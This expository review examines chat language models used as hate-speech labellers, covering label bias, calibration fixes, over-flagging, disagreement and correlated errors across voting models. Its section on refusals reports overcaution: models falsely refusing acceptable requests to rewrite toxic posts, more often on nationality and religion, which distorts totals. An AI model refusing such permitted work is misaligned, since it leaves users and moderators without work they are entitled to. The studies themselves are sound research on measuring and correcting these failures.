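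One explanation is that models favour words that are common in their training text. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, give the example of "good", which a model may choose over "atrocious" because "good" appeared more often in training. But where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, Guo and Yuan found that the model favoured the more common word in only 7 of 14 cases. The model's preference before it was given any examples predicted the direction of the bias better, matching it in 33 of 45 cases. Word frequency may contribute to that preference, but it can't explain all of it.

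Guo and Yuan's experiment includes the base and chat versions of one model, LLaDA 8B, which fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. For 14 of 20 word pairs, each version gave one of the two words as its label at least 80% of the time, though the 14 pairs were not the same for both versions. Chat tuning therefore changed which words the model favoured but did not reduce the number of badly biased pairs.

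Label length matters too, because multiplying token probabilities favours short labels. When Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense had Llama 3.1 8B sort questions by topic, it chose "Health" and "Sports" far too often. Averaging the token probabilities overcorrected, because "Finance" is almost certain after "Business &", which raises the average for "Business & Finance" even when the question is about something else. Giving each label a one-token code avoids the problem but brings back the letter and position effects.

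### Correction with an empty input or a batch average

If a model favours "hateful" when there is no post to judge, it should be possible to measure that preference and remove it. The best-known method, contextual calibration, does this in three steps, which *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) sets out:

1. Keep the prompt, but replace the post with inputs that carry no information, such as "N/A", a mask placeholder and an empty string.
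2. Average the label probabilities over these inputs.
3. Divide each real post's label probabilities by these averages, then rescale them to sum to one.

Suppose a model gives "hateful" an average probability of 75% on the empty inputs and 60% on a real post. Dividing each label's probability on the post by its average on the empty inputs gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.8 for "hateful" and 0.40/0.25 = 1.6 for "not hateful". After rescaling these to sum to 1, "hateful" has a probability of 33%, so the label changes to "not hateful".

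Batch calibration estimates the preference from real posts. It averages each label's log-probability over a batch and subtracts that average from that label's log-probability for each post. If the average log-odds of "hateful" in the batch are 1.1, the post with 60% again ends up at 33%. The method requires a collection of posts before it can correct any of them, but the posts can be unlabelled.

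Bhatt and Ivanova compared both methods with their own, which averages over 100 labelled questions with equal numbers for each label. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for three of their datasets:

| Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy before | Empty inputs | Batch average | Balanced labelled set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading questions, base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading questions, tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
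| MultiNLI, base | 49.2% | +8.7 | +8.8 | +9.9 |
| MultiNLI, tuned | 59.7% | +4.4 | +3.6 | +4.7 |
| MMLU science and maths, base | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| MMLU science and maths, tuned | 56.5% | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Across the ten datasets, the balanced set raised accuracy by an average of 7.0 points for the base model and 1.6 for the tuned one, which had less bias to remove. Empty inputs helped on yes-or-no questions but made the base model much worse on MMLU.

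Using empty inputs to correct label bias fails when the model's reaction to "N/A" differs from its preference on real texts. Reif and Schwartz found that this correction substantially worsened label bias in instruction-tuned models, perhaps because empty inputs are unlike the well-formed requests in the tuning data. In Iqbal and colleagues' tests on financial news and hate speech, it lowered the macro-F1 score (which gives every label equal weight) of every model used without task training, by 7.6 to 27 points. The method also fails with long labels. An empty input might give "Health" a probability of 0.2 and "Business & Finance" 0.0001, so dividing by these probabilities greatly favours the long label. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B on one dataset fell from 83 to 1. Averaging over the tokens before dividing raised it to 93, but the same change lowered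 the score on a simpler news dataset from 84 to 78.

Batch averages worked better than empty inputs in Guo and Yuan's experiment. They restored balance in all 45 cases where a model had given nearly everything the same label, and accuracy in 36 of them, while empty inputs repaired only 16. But the test sets were balanced, which favours a method that pulls the average towards an even split.

Real moderation data are rarely balanced, so batch correction can remove real differences in label frequency as if they were bias. Suppose 10% of posts are hateful and a well-calibrated model gives "hateful" an average probability of 10%. A common version of batch correction divides each label's probability by its average. A post with a 20% chance of being hateful then gets 0.20/0.10 = 2 for "hateful" and 0.80/0.90 = 0.89 for "not hateful". Rescaling these scores gives a 69% probability of "hateful", although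 four in five such posts are not hateful. Bhatt and Ivanova's balanced set avoids this problem, but it requires labelled examples.

A team can't rely on an old correction after changing the dataset, model or prompt. Bhatt and Ivanova counted a transfer as successful if the correction kept at least 80% of its original improvement in both bias and accuracy. By this measure, 22% of transfers between datasets succeeded, but only 10% of transfers between models or between prompts did.

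### Texts on which annotators disagree

A model can also favour one label too strongly when several labels are reasonable. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30%, with one choice per call. It chose A in all 200 calls. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave 70% and 30%. When they swapped the percentages, it chose B instead, so the instruction did affect its choice.

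Base models already have some difficulty matching a target distribution, and post-training makes it worse. Jang and colleagues gave three pairs of base and tuned models five target distributions, including a fair coin and an even choice among five numbers. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. In one clear exception, tuning reduced Llama's error on the 70/30 target from 0.15 to 0.02.

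For OLMo 2, whose developers published the weights after each stage, the distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. SFT and DPO added similar amounts, and RLVR added less. Each stage builds on the one before, so these figures don't show what DPO or RLVR would do alone. In a second experiment, Jang and colleagues added different proportions of the SFT weight change to the base model and kept the prompt the same. The distance rose with the proportion added, reaching 0.410 at 125%, which strengthens the evidence that SFT increases it. Further training doesn't always increase the distance. A version of Qwen2.5 with extra pretraining on code had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than its base model's.

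Survey questions test what a model knows better than asking it to describe a distribution that the prompt has just stated, which is easy. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 questions from US opinion polls as 100 people with different demographic profiles. The pooled answers had an average distance of 0.46 from the real results. On 20 of the questions, 57% of the profile-question pairs produced the same answer in all 50 repeated calls, although real people with the same profile disagree. Varying the order of the options, the wording and the place of the profile in the prompt reduced the distance to 0.36, while asking the model directly for the distribution of answers instead reduced it to 0.22.

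A model that gives the same answer on every call would also hide disagreement among annotators. If 70% of them would call a certain kind of post hateful, a chat model that always answers "hateful" matches the majority, but running it 20 times on each post doesn't reveal the other 30%. For such posts, it makes more sense to ask the model what share of annotators would choose each label. Jang and colleagues didn't test this on hate speech, and an error of 0.22 is still large, so a team would need to compare the estimates with real annotations first.

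### From biased labels to wrong totals

Label bias matters most when a team uses the labels to estimate how common something is. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful. A model that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless posts reports 900 + 1,350 = 2,250 hateful posts. The estimate is 22.5% when the truth is 10%, even though the model labels 85.5% of the posts correctly. With π for the true share, s for the share of hateful posts it catches and f for the share of harmless posts it flags, the reported share is

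$$q=\pi s+(1-\pi)f$$

The same model would report the right total if 60% of the posts were hateful, because the hateful posts it missed and the posts it wrongly flagged would each make up 6% of all posts. It would also understate a trend. If the true share doubled from 10% to 20%, the reported share would rise only from 22.5% to 30%.

Iqbal and colleagues measured this kind of distortion using a model's implicit prior, its average label distribution over a set of texts. For a calibrated model, the implicit prior matches the true label frequencies. On HateXplain, a dataset of hateful, offensive and ordinary posts, their three decision models put between 44% and 58% of their probability on hate speech, which made up only 30.9% of the posts. Summing these probabilities would therefore overestimate the number of hateful posts. On requests to a digital assistant, the implicit priors were close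 to the true frequencies, so a model can have a strong label bias on one task and almost none on another.

They also used the implicit prior to correct for changes in label frequencies without any labelled data. Write π̂ for the implicit prior on earlier posts and q̂ for the estimated frequencies in the new ones, which starts equal to π̂. The method alternates between two steps:

$$\tilde p(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,\frac{\hat q(y)}{\hat\pi(y)},\qquad \hat q(y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde p(y\mid x_i)$$

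If the model's average probability of "hateful" rises from 50% on last month's posts to 60% on this month's, the method assumes that hate speech has become more common and raises the probability for each post. It then recalculates the average and repeats the adjustment until the probabilities stabilise. For Jev, a commercial decision model, this reduced the average ECE from 0.271 to 0.254 on versions of HateXplain with altered label frequencies.

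This correction adjusts for changes in the mix of posts but leaves the model's original bias in place. If the implicit prior is 50% and the true share is 31%, predictions on a new batch with the same mix still average about 50%, so the correction has no effect. Starting from the true frequencies instead increased the calibration error of every model without task training, on both hate speech and financial news. With that starting point, the method treats the model's bias as a change in the posts.

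To estimate the total itself, the team can label a sample of posts by hand, measure s and f, and solve the earlier equation for the true share:

$$\pi=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15), or 10%. The correction stays valid when hate speech becomes more or less common, as long as the content of hateful posts and of harmless posts doesn't change much. If a new slur spreads and the model misses it, s falls, and the team has to label new posts to find out by how much.

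## Do chat models over-flag hateful or sensitive text, and is their training the cause?

Chat models may wrongly flag an especially large share of harmless posts. Developers train these models not to produce hateful text, which could teach them to treat any mention of a minority group as a sign of hate. In *Don't Go To Extremes*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence of over-flagging. They tested Llama 2 7B Chat, Mixtral 8x7B and GPT-3.5 Turbo on three datasets of implicit hate speech, which expresses hostility indirectly. They removed posts with profanity, kept equal numbers of hateful and benign posts, and tried five prompts.

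They published precision P (the share of flagged posts that were hateful) and recall R (the share of hateful posts that the model flagged). With equal numbers of hateful and benign posts, these determine the false-positive rate, which is the share of benign posts that the model called hateful:

$$f=R\,\frac{1-P}{P}$$

The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the five prompts:

| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
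|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 33% to 63% | 18% to 41% | 5% to 18% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51% to 99% | 21% to 100% | 0% to 22% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20% to 32% | 7% to 13% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to benign posts that mention a social group or a sensitive topic, such as a news item about vandals targeting Black women. They say ToxiGen's benign posts lack one or the other. But they compared whole datasets and did not count errors separately for posts that name a group, so the mention may explain only part of the difference. The prompt also had a large effect. With the options "A: Yes" and "B: No", Mixtral called every SBIC post hateful but missed 84% of the hateful posts in ToxiGen.

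Confidence stayed within a narrow range on both easy and hard datasets. On Latent Hatred, most of Llama 2's token probabilities were above 0.9, while Mixtral's were mainly between 0.5 and 0.7. Llama 2's calibration error fell from 0.154 on Latent Hatred to 0.041 on ToxiGen, largely because it was right more often on ToxiGen. The models' stated confidence was usually between 70% and 80%. The prompt may have encouraged this, because its six worked examples gave confidences of 60%, 70% or 90%, averaging 73%.

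### Offensive words, topics and the word "you"

A simple explanation for over-flagging is that models react to swear words and slurs. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested this on comments that human annotators had not labelled as hateful, offensive or toxic. They used GPT-4o-mini to separate comments with offensive terms from those without. GPT-4o then judged each comment in two ways, by answering yes or no to whether it was toxic and by rating its toxicity from 1 to 5. These are the false-positive rates, counting ratings of 4 and 5 as toxic:

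| Dataset | Offensive terms, yes/no | Offensive terms, rating | No offensive terms, yes/no | No offensive terms, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IsHate | 73% | 57% | 7.9% | 3.0% |
| SBIC | 36% | 18% | 7.2% | 2.4% |
| Civil Comments | 49% | 17% | 5.6% | 0.9% |

Offensive terms greatly increased the error rate. But most benign comments don't contain any, so comments without them still made up 42% of all false positives with the yes/no prompt and 24% with ratings. If the threshold for toxicity included a rating of 3, GPT-4o would flag 15% to 20% of the comments without offensive terms.

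The 73% for IsHate is probably too high. IsHate's annotators marked hate speech, but the prompt asked GPT-4o about toxicity. An insult that has nothing to do with a protected group can be toxic without being hate speech, so GPT-4o may have been right about some of the texts counted as errors.

To find out which topics go with the remaining errors, Wang, Yu and colleagues took short comments without offensive terms and asked three models to imagine who might have written each one and in what situation. They then measured how much closer the imagined scenario was to a topic than the original comment was. If g is this difference, the score for a topic is

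$$I=P(g>0)-P(g<0)$$

The scores for comments the model wrongly flagged and comments it correctly passed differed most on debate, conspiracy and politics, and much less on racial topics. This is some evidence against the idea that mentions of minority groups are the main trigger for wrong flags, at least in this dataset of news comments.

Imagined scenarios don't show what caused a label, so Wang, Yu and colleagues also put a short introduction before each of 5,000 benign comments, attributing the comment either to "a politician" in a discussion about politics or to "someone". The political version raised the false-positive rate from 0.60% to 0.86% for GPT-4, from 0.98% to 1.88% for GPT-3.5 and from 5.56% to 6.16% for Llama 3.1 8B. Attributing the comment to a Republican produced the largest increase for GPT-3.5 and Llama, about 1 percentage point. Political context can therefore cause false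 positives, but the effect in this test was small.

The word "you" has a much larger effect. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue and Vance, 2026) compared current chat models with crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments. The raters called 7.6% of the comments toxic, while Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged 22%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 flagged 27% on a smaller sample. Among comments that the raters had judged non-toxic, Haiku flagged 12% of those without "you" or a related word and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater's false-positive rate rose only from 6% to 10% between the same two groups.

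Yue and Vance then changed the pronouns. In one set of clearly non-toxic replies, replacing "you" with "they" or "them" lowered Haiku's flag rate from 28.4% to 19.5%. Adding "you" to other comments raised their flag rate. This is good evidence that the wording itself causes many of the false positives. A heated but harmless reply to another user is therefore more likely to be flagged than the same opinion about someone absent.

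### Errors in the other direction

Chat models can also miss most examples of a category. In *Are Chatbots Reliable Text Annotators?* (2025), Kristensen-McLachlan, Canavan and colleagues asked models to find news tweets containing an "exemplar", a person mentioned in connection with the story. With a generic prompt and no examples, GPT-4's recall was as low as 0.1, so it missed about nine in ten of these tweets. The human coders agreed well, but "exemplar" is a specialist term that people rarely use in this sense. The result comes from only 200 tweets and doesn't concern hate speech, but it shows that a model can badly under-apply a label it interprets differently from the codebook.

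On offensive language, some models also miss far more than they wrongly flag. Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, tested three chat models with about 7 billion parameters on tweets:

| Model | Hateful tweets missed | Non-hateful tweets flagged | Offensive tweets missed | Inoffensive tweets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | 31.6% | 23.9% | 72.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral Instruct | 5.1% | 60.4% | 31.2% | 16.5% |
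| Qwen2.5 Instruct | 6.5% | 53.3% | 26.3% | 18.1% |

Mistral and Qwen over-flagged hate speech, but on offensive language their false negative rates were higher than their false positive rates. General caution would not explain this difference between the tasks. Zephyr correctly estimated that 43.0% of the tweets were hateful, but only because its false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

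The models also labelled too many tweets in a set about abortion as taking no position. Opposition was expressed in 67.5% of the tweets, but Mistral and Qwen each found it in only 43.9% and Zephyr in 27.9%.

Newer models make fewer errors on some data, but can still lean towards flagging. *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5-mini to label machine-written texts that people had already labelled. The model called 748 benign texts hateful (about 18% of the benign texts) and 270 hateful texts benign (about 7% of the hateful texts). Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.75 for texts about Asian people and 0.96 for texts about Christians. F1 doesn't show whether the weaker results came from over-flagging or from missed hate speech.

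### Refusing to process a text

Refusing to label a post is a different failure from labelling it wrongly. If a moderator asks whether a post is hateful and the model declines to answer, the model may have recognised the post correctly but misjudged whether it should do the task. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (Im, Yuan and Färber, 2026) makes this distinction explicit by defining a refusal as false if the request was acceptable, whether or not the text was toxic.

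In one study, nine chat models refused between about 3% and 32% of requests to rewrite toxic texts in a non-toxic way, depending on the model and dataset. These figures count replies that rewrote the text but added moral advice as refusals, so they overstate how often a user would get no rewrite. The share of texts about nationality was 1.63 times as large among the refusals as in the data overall. The ratio was 1.49 for religion, 1.36 for political ideologies and 0.81 for gender.

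Refusals also depended on the language. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 11.8% of HateXplain posts in English, but 1.1% when the posts were first translated into Chinese and its rewrites translated back. The model was not asked to label the posts, so the lower refusal rate doesn't show that it had stopped recognising hate speech.

When refusals are more common on hateful posts, they distort the totals even if every label is right. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 posts are hateful, and a model refuses 20% of the hateful posts and 2% of the others. The team's estimate then depends on how it treats the refusals:

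| Treatment of refusals | Estimated share of hateful posts |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 8.3% |
| Count them as "not hateful" | 8.0% |
| Count them as "hateful" | 11.8% |

None of these gives the true 10%. Sending the refused posts to a human reviewer would avoid the problem. Reading only the label probabilities would hide the refusals, as it did for Llama 2.

### Is safety training the cause?

If safety training causes over-flagging, a chat model should flag more harmless posts than its base model does, especially posts that name a group. The studies above can't test this because they compared finished chat models with people or with one another.

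One comparison with base models suggests that tuning can make a model under-flag harmful text, at least in one model family. *A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tested how well models could identify harmful replies from an assistant. Instruction-tuned models generally did better than base models. But the tuned Mistral 7B missed most harmful replies, with a recall as low as 0.066 on one dataset, although at least 89% of the replies it flagged were harmful. Judging a chatbot's reply differs from judging a user's post, so this doesn't settle whether tuning makes models over-flag users' posts.

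Selvaganapathy and Nasim (2026), in *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit*, compared heavily safety-trained models with "uncensored" ones that had minimal safety training. The safety-trained models were 69.0% accurate at labelling hate speech, and the uncensored ones 64.1%. Their 2025 preprint had reported a much larger gap, with 78.7% for the safety-trained models. Overall accuracy doesn't show whether safety training increased false positives while reducing missed hate speech. Selvaganapathy and Nasim also caution that the comparison reflects models as deployed, not safety training in isolation.

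In Kotte's results, Mistral Instruct flagged 60% of non-hateful tweets and Zephyr flagged 24%. Both models are based on versions of Mistral 7B and should share much of their pretraining, so post-training probably contributed to the difference, though this evidence is indirect. Kotte describes Zephyr as heavily preference-optimised, so more preference training doesn't necessarily mean more flagging. When the prompt included instructions about safety, fairness and avoiding harm, each model called slightly fewer tweets hateful.

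Over-flagging doesn't seem to require a reluctance to answer harmful requests either. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, the version Kotte tested, complied with about 70% of the harmful requests in a benchmark. A model can therefore comply with most harmful requests and still call most harmless tweets hateful.

Mismatched labels could account for many of the errors on IsHate, but they don't explain the effect of the word "you", because Yue and Vance gave the models the same question and definitions that the raters received. Even among comments that no rater had called toxic or insulting, Haiku flagged 8% of those without "you" and 43% of those that used it four or more times. Raters who also saw the comment being replied to did not find more toxicity in deeper replies, where "you" is more common.

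The definition in the prompt can still change many labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Paschalides and colleagues in which supplying a definition of hate speech changed up to 28% of the predictions made by Jev, the commercial decision model, but did not consistently improve them. Models also disagree about slurs in positive sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication, Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated the slurs as harmful even there, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. Neither approach is wrong unless the moderator's rules specify how to treat such sentences.

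Pretraining is another possible source. Online text often associates certain groups with hostility, and a model could learn these associations before any safety training. *Aligning to What?* (2025) trained models with RLHF and found that covert racial biases were already present after pretraining and that RLHF did not meaningfully change them. It measured biases in general, not false positives on hate speech. Reward models may add to the problem, since *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) found that they systematically give lower scores to references to minority groups. Nobody has shown whether that bias affects a chat model's labels.

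Over-flagging doesn't require chat training, since older classifiers do it too. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) found that "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the machine-written texts that Perspective API, Google's toxicity classifier, scored as toxic, compared with 0.7% of all the texts. In a rough check of 50 texts, one researcher judged 32% to be false positives and 34% to be unclear. These classifiers learned from human labels, so they could have picked up the association between "gay" and toxicity from annotators or from an unbalanced set of examples.

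The evidence therefore supports the claim that several chat models over-flag, but it doesn't show that safety training is the cause. To test this directly, researchers could train two copies of one base model on the same instructions, adding safety examples for only one copy. They would then give both copies the same definition of hate speech and the same posts, with group names swapped or removed, and count false positives and missed hate speech. *Refuse without Refusal* studies refusals in a similar way, starting from base models and tuning them.

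Researchers would also need to check whether safety training had only made the model more likely to flag every post. Suppose it added 1 to the log-odds of "hateful" for every post. A harmless post at 40% would rise to 64%, and the model would flag it. But the order of the posts would stay the same, so a moderator could undo the change by raising the threshold. If the increase applied only to posts that name a group, harmless posts about Muslims could score higher than hateful posts that name no group, and no single threshold would separate them correctly.

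## Do different chat models make the same mistakes?

If one chat model flags too many harmless posts, the moderator's team could run a second model on the same posts and send a post to a human reviewer whenever the two disagree. With two labels, a disagreement means that exactly one of the models is wrong. But if both call a harmless post "hateful", nobody checks it. This is a shared error, a case that two or more models get wrong in the same way. The second model helps less the more often its mistakes fall on the same posts as the first model's.

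### How often two models are wrong together

Score each model 1 on a post it labels wrongly and 0 on a post it labels correctly. The error correlation ρ is the correlation between two models' scores over the same posts. It is 0 when the errors are independent and rises as the models fail on the same posts. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, combine it with the models' error rates, p₁ and p₂, to get the rate at which both are wrong:

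$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}$$

They apply the formula to false claims that two models both accept as true, but it holds for any labels. Suppose one model mislabels 10% of posts and the other 5%:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Models disagree | Better model's errors that disagreement exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 14% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 10% | 51% |
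| 0.69 | 5% | 5% | 0% |

The last row is the limit, because the two models can't both be wrong on more posts than the better model gets wrong. On 10,000 posts, the better model makes 500 mistakes. Comparing its labels with the second model's exposes 450 of them if the errors are independent, about 250 if the correlation is 0.3, and none at the limit. A higher correlation also leaves fewer disagreements for reviewers to check, which a team could mistake for a sign that the labels are good.

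When there are more than two labels, two models can both misclassify an item but choose different wrong labels. The joint error rate is then only an upper limit on how often they make the same mistake, so researchers also need to know how often the wrong answers match.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

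| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both wrong | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In their third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions, with 1,800 pairs in all. Here they subtracted the human ratings from each model's ratings, then correlated these differences across models. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65.

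The last column of the table assumes that a model is equally likely to pick any of the wrong options, which makes the agreement look more surprising than it is. Suppose a question has three wrong options, and models that miss it choose them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. Two models that choose independently then give the same wrong answer 54% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that any claim of excessive agreement depends on the researcher's choice of baseline, models and questions. The baseline matters less to the moderator's team, because a wrong label that both models give escapes review whether or not the text was unusually misleading.

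More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested whether this was only because accurate models tend to come from the same few companies. In a regression on the HuggingFace data, sharing a company added 6.6 percentage points to the agreement rate and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. More accurate models still agreed more often after adjusting for both. The regression on Helm adjusted for the company but not the architecture. It predicted an agreement rate of 60% for two models of average accuracy from different companies and 74% for two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate.

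The regression doesn't explain why accuracy has this effect. Accurate models may make few mistakes on easy questions, where a model might fail for reasons specific to it. Their remaining mistakes would then be mostly on questions that have one very tempting wrong option or a wrong answer key.

### A measure of similarity that adjusts for chance

Accurate models agree often just because they are both right, so raw agreement exaggerates how alike their mistakes are. To correct for this, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, devised a measure called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). It starts with the probability that two models would give the same answer if each drew its answer from its own probabilities, averaged over N questions:

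$$c_{\text{obs}}=\frac1N\sum_x\sum_o p_1(o\mid x)\,p_2(o\mid x)$$

It then calculates the agreement expected from two unrelated models. Write p̄ for the average probability that a model gives to the correct option. If every question has K options and each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong ones, the expected agreement is

$$c_{\text{exp}}=\bar p_1\bar p_2+\frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{K-1}$$

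CAPA is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the models actually reach:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Suppose two models label posts with complete certainty and are each right 90% of the time. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of posts (81% both right and 1% both wrong). If they agree on 90%, κ is 0.08/0.18, or 0.44. With two labels, full certainty and equal error rates, κ equals the error correlation ρ.

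Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy, both on MMLU-Pro and on a set of hard reasoning tasks. Similarity was only slightly higher on the hardest questions than on the rest, so they conclude that question difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it also depends on confidence. If two models always choose the same label and are right on 70% of posts, κ is 0.14 when both give every chosen label a probability of 70%. With the same labels, κ is 1 when both give them a probability of 100%. The trend with accuracy also appeared when Goel and colleagues ignored the probabilities and used only the chosen answers, so confidence can't fully explain it. Confidence is a more serious problem when comparing base models with chat models, because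 post-training usually raises it.

### Pairing models from different families

Teams often choose a second model from another developer in the hope that it will make different mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families, which judged true and false claims from five datasets. For the comparison between families they used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict from a model's internal activations whether a claim is true. They fitted each probe in two ways:

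| Probe | Error correlation, same family | Error correlation, different families | Both accept a false claim, same family | Both accept a false claim, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean | 0.36 | 0.26 | 9.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | 0.42 | 0.35 | 8.4% | 8.9% |

Pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted a false claim. This is because about half of the joint error rate was the overlap expected by chance, the p₁p₂ term in the joint-error formula, and a lower correlation reduces only the other half. The models from the two single-model families were also less accurate than average, which raised the error rate for mixed pairs. When Gorbett and colleagues left those families out, the mass-mean figures for shared errors remained 9.8% and 8.9%.

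Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so the average for same-family or mixed pairs is a poor predictor of the figure for any particular pair. A team would learn more by testing the two models it plans to use on posts with known labels.

These figures come from probes and may not apply exactly to written labels. Gorbett and colleagues also measured shared errors using the probability each model gave to "Yes" when asked if a claim was true. By this measure, pairs of models accepted the same false claim 30.2% of the time, largely because the models answered "Yes" too often. The rate fell to 13.3% with a stricter threshold that made the models accept as many claims as the mass-mean probes did. A label preference shared by two models can therefore cause many shared errors even when the models are not especially likely to misread the same texts.

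Some shared errors can be detected without correct labels. Gorbett and colleagues showed each model a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so two models that each accept both share an error. A moderator could similarly ask whether a post is hateful and, in a separate prompt, whether it is harmless. On four datasets, with the models' preference for "Yes" removed, this check detected 30% to 78% of the shared errors. It misses cases where both models give consistent but wrong answers, such as calling a harmless post hateful and denying that it is harmless.

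Other studies disagree on how much the model family matters. *Hidden Clones* (2026), which tested 17 models that answer questions about images, found an average error correlation of 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a large Qwen model's errors were more similar to a Gemma model's than to a smaller Qwen model's. A second checking stage helped most when its errors differed from those of the judge it replaced. The gain was 10.0 points for the least similar combination and 3.0 for the most similar, but only six combinations were tested.

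### What happens when models vote

Adding more models and taking a majority vote works well when their errors are independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested how far this holds for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. The tasks came from three datasets in which 100 people had labelled every item, and their majority label counted as correct. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the likelier of two explanations.

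Kohli summarised the panel with a formula from survey statistics. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ̄, the effective number of votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

On MNLI the average correlation was 0.391, so the average of nine judges' votes was as variable as the average of 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes, and at the same correlation an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.6.

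| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote | Best single judge | Predicted vote with independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 MNLI items, but even then about 29 of the labels were wrong. Changing the prompt hardly affected the correlation between the judges' errors, while asking the judges to reason first raised it to 0.456. Using only the best judge from each family didn't help, since those seven judges were equivalent to only 1.93 independent votes.

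A test of Colombian law gave a similar result with newer models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 four-option questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The average model was right about 75% of the time. If 15 models of that accuracy made independent errors, their majority vote would be right about 98% of the time.

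The 87% may exaggerate the agreement. Manrique and colleagues don't explain how they counted questions that only one model missed. If they included them, each would count as agreement automatically, because there was only one wrong answer. The shortfall in the vote doesn't depend on how these questions were counted.

Voting still did better than picking a model at random. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models in the law test and was about 4.5 points more accurate than the average judge on MNLI. A team with no labelled posts doesn't know which model is best, so a vote gives it some protection against a poor choice. With a few hundred labelled posts, the team could usually find one of the better models, which may help more than adding voters. On 98.4% of the law questions, at least one model was right, but the votes alone aren't enough to tell which one.

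A team can also choose voters for their differences. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared the ways in which 38 models write. They took two models' replies to the same open-ended prompt and compressed them as computer files, separately and together. Write S for the compressed size of the reply that compresses smaller, L for that of the other reply, and T for the compressed size of the two together. The distance between the replies is

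$$\text{distance}=\frac{T-S}{L}$$

If two replies compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately and to 700 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. Replies that share more patterns have a smaller combined file and therefore a smaller distance. Tieman and Markou then removed the part of the distance that the replies' length and mix of characters would predict.

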